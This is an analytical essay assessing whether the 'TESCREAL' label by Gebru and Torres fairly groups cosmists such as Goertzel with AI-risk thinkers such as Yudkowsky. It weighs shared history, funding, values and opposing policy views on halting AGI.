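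When asked how many people may die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky wrote that enough should survive to reproduce and feed themselves, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres concludes that doomers mind the loss of the posthuman future more than the deaths of eight billion people. The quotation is good evidence for this, since most people who dread human extinction would have mentioned their children before the stars. Torres may be right about some longtermists, but people can fear extinction without any interest in space, and space is not part of the technical argument that AGI will probably kill everyone.

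A little algebra shows how a shared vision can lead to opposite policies. Suppose two people care only about a long posthuman future, whose value is U. Let p be the chance that AGI destroys it if developers go ahead now, d the amount by which a delay would lower that chance, and s the chance that something else ruins the future during the delay. Going ahead is worth (1 − p)U, and waiting is worth (1 − p + d)(1 − s)U. They should wait if

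(1 − p + d)(1 − s) > 1 − p.

U cancels out of the comparison. An optimist who puts p at 0.1, d at 0.01 and s at 0.02 gets 0.892 for waiting and 0.9 for going ahead, and so goes ahead. A pessimist who puts p at 0.8, d at 0.1 and s at 0.02 gets 0.294 for waiting and 0.2 for going ahead, and so waits. Torres is therefore right that such people can want the same future and still disagree completely about what to do. But the same calculation shows that we can't tell from the future they want which of them will call for a halt.

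The camps disagree about more than the probability of catastrophe. Legg takes the danger much more seriously than Goertzel does but has kept building AGI. Goertzel thinks a halt to development would fail and leave AGI to a small elite, so he could raise his estimate of the danger considerably and still oppose a halt.

According to Globaia's digest, Gebru and Torres also argue that people use both stories to justify building AGI, with paradise as the prize and doom as the reason only the right people can be trusted to build it. This fairly describes how some AI companies present themselves. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who now wants nobody to build AGI, and it fits Goertzel even less, because he made much the same complaint as Gebru and Torres when he attacked "Friendly AI vanguardism" in 2015.

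### Is it one creed?

Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, gave the fullest reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the galaxy. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, makes a similar criticism, naming Gebru and Torres among the sceptics who risk treating ideas about AGI as more alike than they are.

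Torres has replied that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists. This answers part of the complaint, but it leaves unclear whether Brennan's worried effective altruist counts as a TESCREAList.

The difficulty comes partly from Torres defining "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same article, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one of its ideologies. Since most of seven is at least four, two people who fit the first definition must share at least one ideology, but they may share only one. For example, one might be a transhumanist, extropian, singularitarian and cosmist, and the other a transhumanist, rationalist, effective altruist and longtermist. Two people who fit the looser definition might share none of the ideologies.

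Goertzel, the bundle's only named cosmist, may fail its stricter test of membership. He is clearly a transhumanist and a cosmist, and he expects a Singularity, but he reaches four only if we count him as an extropian merely because he took part in the Extropians' mailing list.

Brennan nevertheless concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other only because they agree that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it, and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant watching American politics would notice what Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as voting and equality before the law, and we would explain it to him as liberal democracy. The term TESCREAL can help a confused outsider in the same way. But Brennan objects to inferring what every participant in a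 conversation believes from the conversation's premises.

### Does anyone know a cosmist?

Brennan calls cosmism "a near-synonym to extropianism" and suggests in a footnote that without it the remaining letters would spell REALEST. The two terms are close only because Brennan defines extropianism as the belief that we should settle space and create or become many kinds of posthuman minds, which is a fairly good definition of cosmism. The historical Extropians were also mostly libertarians, unlike Goertzel. And if two of the seven movements were nearly the same, the bundle would be more unified.

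Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has joked that he has never met a cosmist but is apparently great friends with them. His remark is decent evidence that cosmists play little part in the rationalist community today. It doesn't show that they never did, because SIAI had a very well-known cosmist among its advisers in 2010. Torres could also answer that Habryka must have met plenty of people who want to fill the galaxy with minds, whatever they call themselves.

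In a 2023 essay, the sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh accused Gebru and Torres of conspiracy thinking, arguing that the pair group contradictory philosophies together and overlook a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology. Hughes has a stake in the matter because he is a socialist transhumanist, and he and Bostrom founded IEET, the think tank that republished Goertzel's attack on the Scary Idea.

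The charge of conspiracy theory goes too far. Gebru and Torres rely on published books, old mailing lists and public donations, and they don't claim that anybody is secretly directing events. According to Globaia, many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies. But Hughes and Sennesh are right that Gebru and Torres count both enthusiasm for AGI and terror of it as signs of the same worldview, which makes their theory hard to test. A fairer test would be whether people with no posthuman hopes also fear extinction from AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio do, and neither came to the subject through transhumanism.

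### The conversation in Mindplex

In October 2023, R.U. Sirius interviewed Torres about the TESCREAL bundle for Mindplex, a magazine from Goertzel's network. Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, calls Goertzel "the captain of the ship" at Mindplex. Sirius had also edited the magazine of Humanity+, which Goertzel chaired, and had written about cosmism with him. He was not neutral about Goertzel, but he clearly enjoyed much of Torres's criticism.

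Sirius said he knew Goertzel to be a humanist and "more or less a liberal or even better", who wanted to lift everybody up, not enslave or kill living people. He recalled that when he edited the magazine, around 2007 to 2010, transhumanists talked mostly about living longer. He didn't remember anybody wanting to sacrifice the living to trillions of imaginary descendants.

Torres agreed that transhumanists vary a great deal, and said that even the first arguments for a posthuman future had much to do with its advocates' hopes of living forever. According to Torres, the emphasis moved to the far future during the 2000s, as people realised how large that future could be. But Torres thought the worst ideas had become the most influential, and that Hughes, for example, had much less influence than Bostrom. Torres said the term TESCREALism should capture the movements' vision of utopia and "gesture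 at the worst aspects of that".

This concession was important because a label designed to point at the worst parts of several movements will make them look bad and rather alike. The label may still be useful for criticism, but it doesn't show what a typical transhumanist or cosmist believes. It tends to leave out, for example, Goertzel's principle of choice and Hughes's socialism.

Sirius also asked how many people in Silicon Valley boardrooms accept the whole bundle. Torres replied that many would not use the word "transhumanism" but would support merging AI with the brain and settling space, and suspected that these ideas were "the water that these people swim in". Asked in effect whether such people would call themselves longtermists, Torres said, "I don't know." The claim that these ideas drive the race therefore rests partly on a guess about what executives believe. Apart from Andreessen,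 Torres knew of nobody who had adopted the bundle's label as an identity.

### A common history, and an older one

Goertzel's early career, from the mailing lists to SIAI, is good evidence that he and Yudkowsky share a history and did not just happen to think alike.

Gebru and Torres have since traced the history further back. In 2023 Torres mentioned the Russian cosmists but said that the bundle referred to the modern form of cosmism. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, dates the movement to the early 1990s but gives it roots in twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian cosmism. Goertzel's publisher had encouraged the connection on the back cover of *Cosmist Manifesto*, which credits Tsiolkovsky and other Russians with introducing the word around 1900 and presents the book as giving it "new life". Goertzel made little use of the Russians in the book itself.

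The Russian cosmists have a different link with existential-risk thought. Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky were concerned with the survival of the species almost a century before Bostrom defined existential risk. Fedorov lived in a country of droughts and famines, and he wanted humanity to stop fighting wars and use its armies to control the weather. He also saw that the Earth would not last forever, so people would have to learn to live elsewhere. Tsiolkovsky wrote in 1911 that the better part of humanity would probably never perish, because it would move from sun to sun as each one died.

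Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky feared nature and looked to technology for rescue, whereas Yudkowsky fears a technology. They have more in common with people who track asteroids than with people who want to halt AI research, and someone who adopted their reasoning unchanged would probably want more powerful machines. Gebru and Torres connect cosmism with existential risk through the hope of a posthuman utopia and through eugenics. Tsiolkovsky, who hoped to perfect humanity by selective breeding, would be better evidence for the eugenics connection than Goertzel. But a resemblance between Tsiolkovsky and Bostrom doesn't show that one influenced the other.

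Even a proven line of descent would not show whether AGI is dangerous. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their language about millenarianism to theological and political writing of the early and middle twentieth century. If questionable origins were enough to discredit an idea, they would also discredit Gebru and Torres's critique.

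### The same people and the same money

Many of the same people were involved in cosmism and existential-risk thought until about 2010. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. It later became Humanity+, where Goertzel served alongside SIAI's president. Torres goes further, calling Bostrom and Goertzel close colleagues. They moved in the same circles, but their best-documented exchange about AI is Goertzel's long attack on Bostrom's book.

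Most of the money has gone to organisations outside cosmism. Globaia lists eight connections between wealthy backers and organisations in the bundle, including Peter Thiel's gifts of more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and his early investment in DeepMind. None of the eight involves an organisation it lists under cosmism. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud. That investment was about fourteen times what SingularityNET raised in its token sale.

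A little of Thiel's money may have reached Goertzel through SIAI's 2008 grant to OpenCog. Since then, the funders of the AI safety movement and of the big laboratories have had many ties to one another but, as far as Globaia's list shows, few to Goertzel. He was near the center of this network of institutions in 2008 and near its edge by 2024.

### What they want from the future

The grouping is more convincing on values. Torres points out in the Mindplex interview that the concept of existential risk was tied to transhumanism from the start, because Bostrom's early account treated anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation as such a risk. By that standard, a permanent ban on AGI could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably afterwards. De Garis, a cosmist, worries about the same loss when he describes a "cosmic tragedy" in which people decide never to build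 artilects.

They can still disagree about what counts as success. De Garis would probably be content with godlike minds whose purposes we can't understand. Yudkowsky would regard a universe full of intelligent machines as a disaster if the machines had lost everything humans value. Goertzel is in between, since he wants joy, growth and choice to continue but expects minds to outgrow most human concerns.

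Gebru adds that all the movements share a utilitarian wish to maximise something. Goertzel comes close to this when he says that growth and joy should increase throughout the universe. But he rejected simple happiness-maximising in 2004, and he has never relied on the enormous numbers of future people that Bostrom and the longtermists use. His grandmother argument is about people who are dying now. Torres's most serious moral charge against the bundle, that its members would neglect or harm the living for the sake of the unborn, therefore fits Goertzel badly. One could fairly accuse him of risking the lives of people alive today, but he does so largely for their sake.

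Existential-risk thought has also spread beyond its founders. A person can want to prevent human extinction because he cares about humans, and Brennan is right that many who worry about AI have no interest in becoming posthuman. The shared values are good evidence about Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel around 2000, but much weaker evidence about somebody who signed a statement on AI risk in 2023.

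### What they think should be done

The grouping fails on beliefs about risk and policy. For comparison, Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

| | Hopes for a posthuman future | Thinks AGI will probably kill everyone | Wants to halt the work on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | yes | no | no |
| De Garis | yes | gives no probability | no, though he wants a public decision |
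| Yudkowsky | yes | yes, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | yes |
| Torres | no | doubts that superintelligence is near | yes |

Yudkowsky shares a hope with Goertzel that Torres does not, but he disagrees with Goertzel about policy and broadly agrees with Torres. Torres's later entry describes the movement as wanting AGI as quickly as possible, under the control of whoever builds it. Yudkowsky rejects the speed. Goertzel wants it but spends much of his time arguing that no builder should be in control, so the description fits the big AI companies better than it fits either man.

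A label can still explain something about people who urge opposite policies, such as why they both think AGI is the most important subject in the world, when most people in 2000 had never heard of it. It may also help to explain why anyone started DeepMind in 2010 or OpenAI in 2015, long before there was much money in general-purpose AI. It is a poorer explanation of why the companies continue, now that they have huge revenues and rivals to beat. Most of their executives would probably stay even if they lost interest in humanity's future in space.

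Torres has kept pressing the case, with more emphasis on politics. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), an interview in the British socialist magazine Tribune, Torres said the aim of a new podcast was "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!", then admitted that this was a bit grandiose. Torres argued that the ideas deserve attention because powerful people hold them, and named Elon Musk, who had recently been in charge of cutting the American government, and Vice-President JD Vance, who regards Thiel as a mentor. This is a reason to study what Musk and Thiel believe, but cosmism adds little to it, since both men could want rockets, longer lives or political power without Goertzel's manifesto.

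People can quarrel and still belong to the same tradition. The Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks were both Marxists, and they fought so bitterly partly because they cared about the same texts and the same revolution. Goertzel and Yudkowsky resemble them in this respect. But Marxism alone doesn't explain why the Bolsheviks seized power in October 1917, because the Mensheviks were also Marxists and opposed it.

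The difference also matters more to some people than to others. Someone who wants no posthuman future can reasonably object to both Goertzel and Yudkowsky, since both hope for one and neither has consulted the public. A legislator voting on whether to stop the training of larger AI systems would get opposite advice from the two men, and Torres's advice would be closer to Yudkowsky's.
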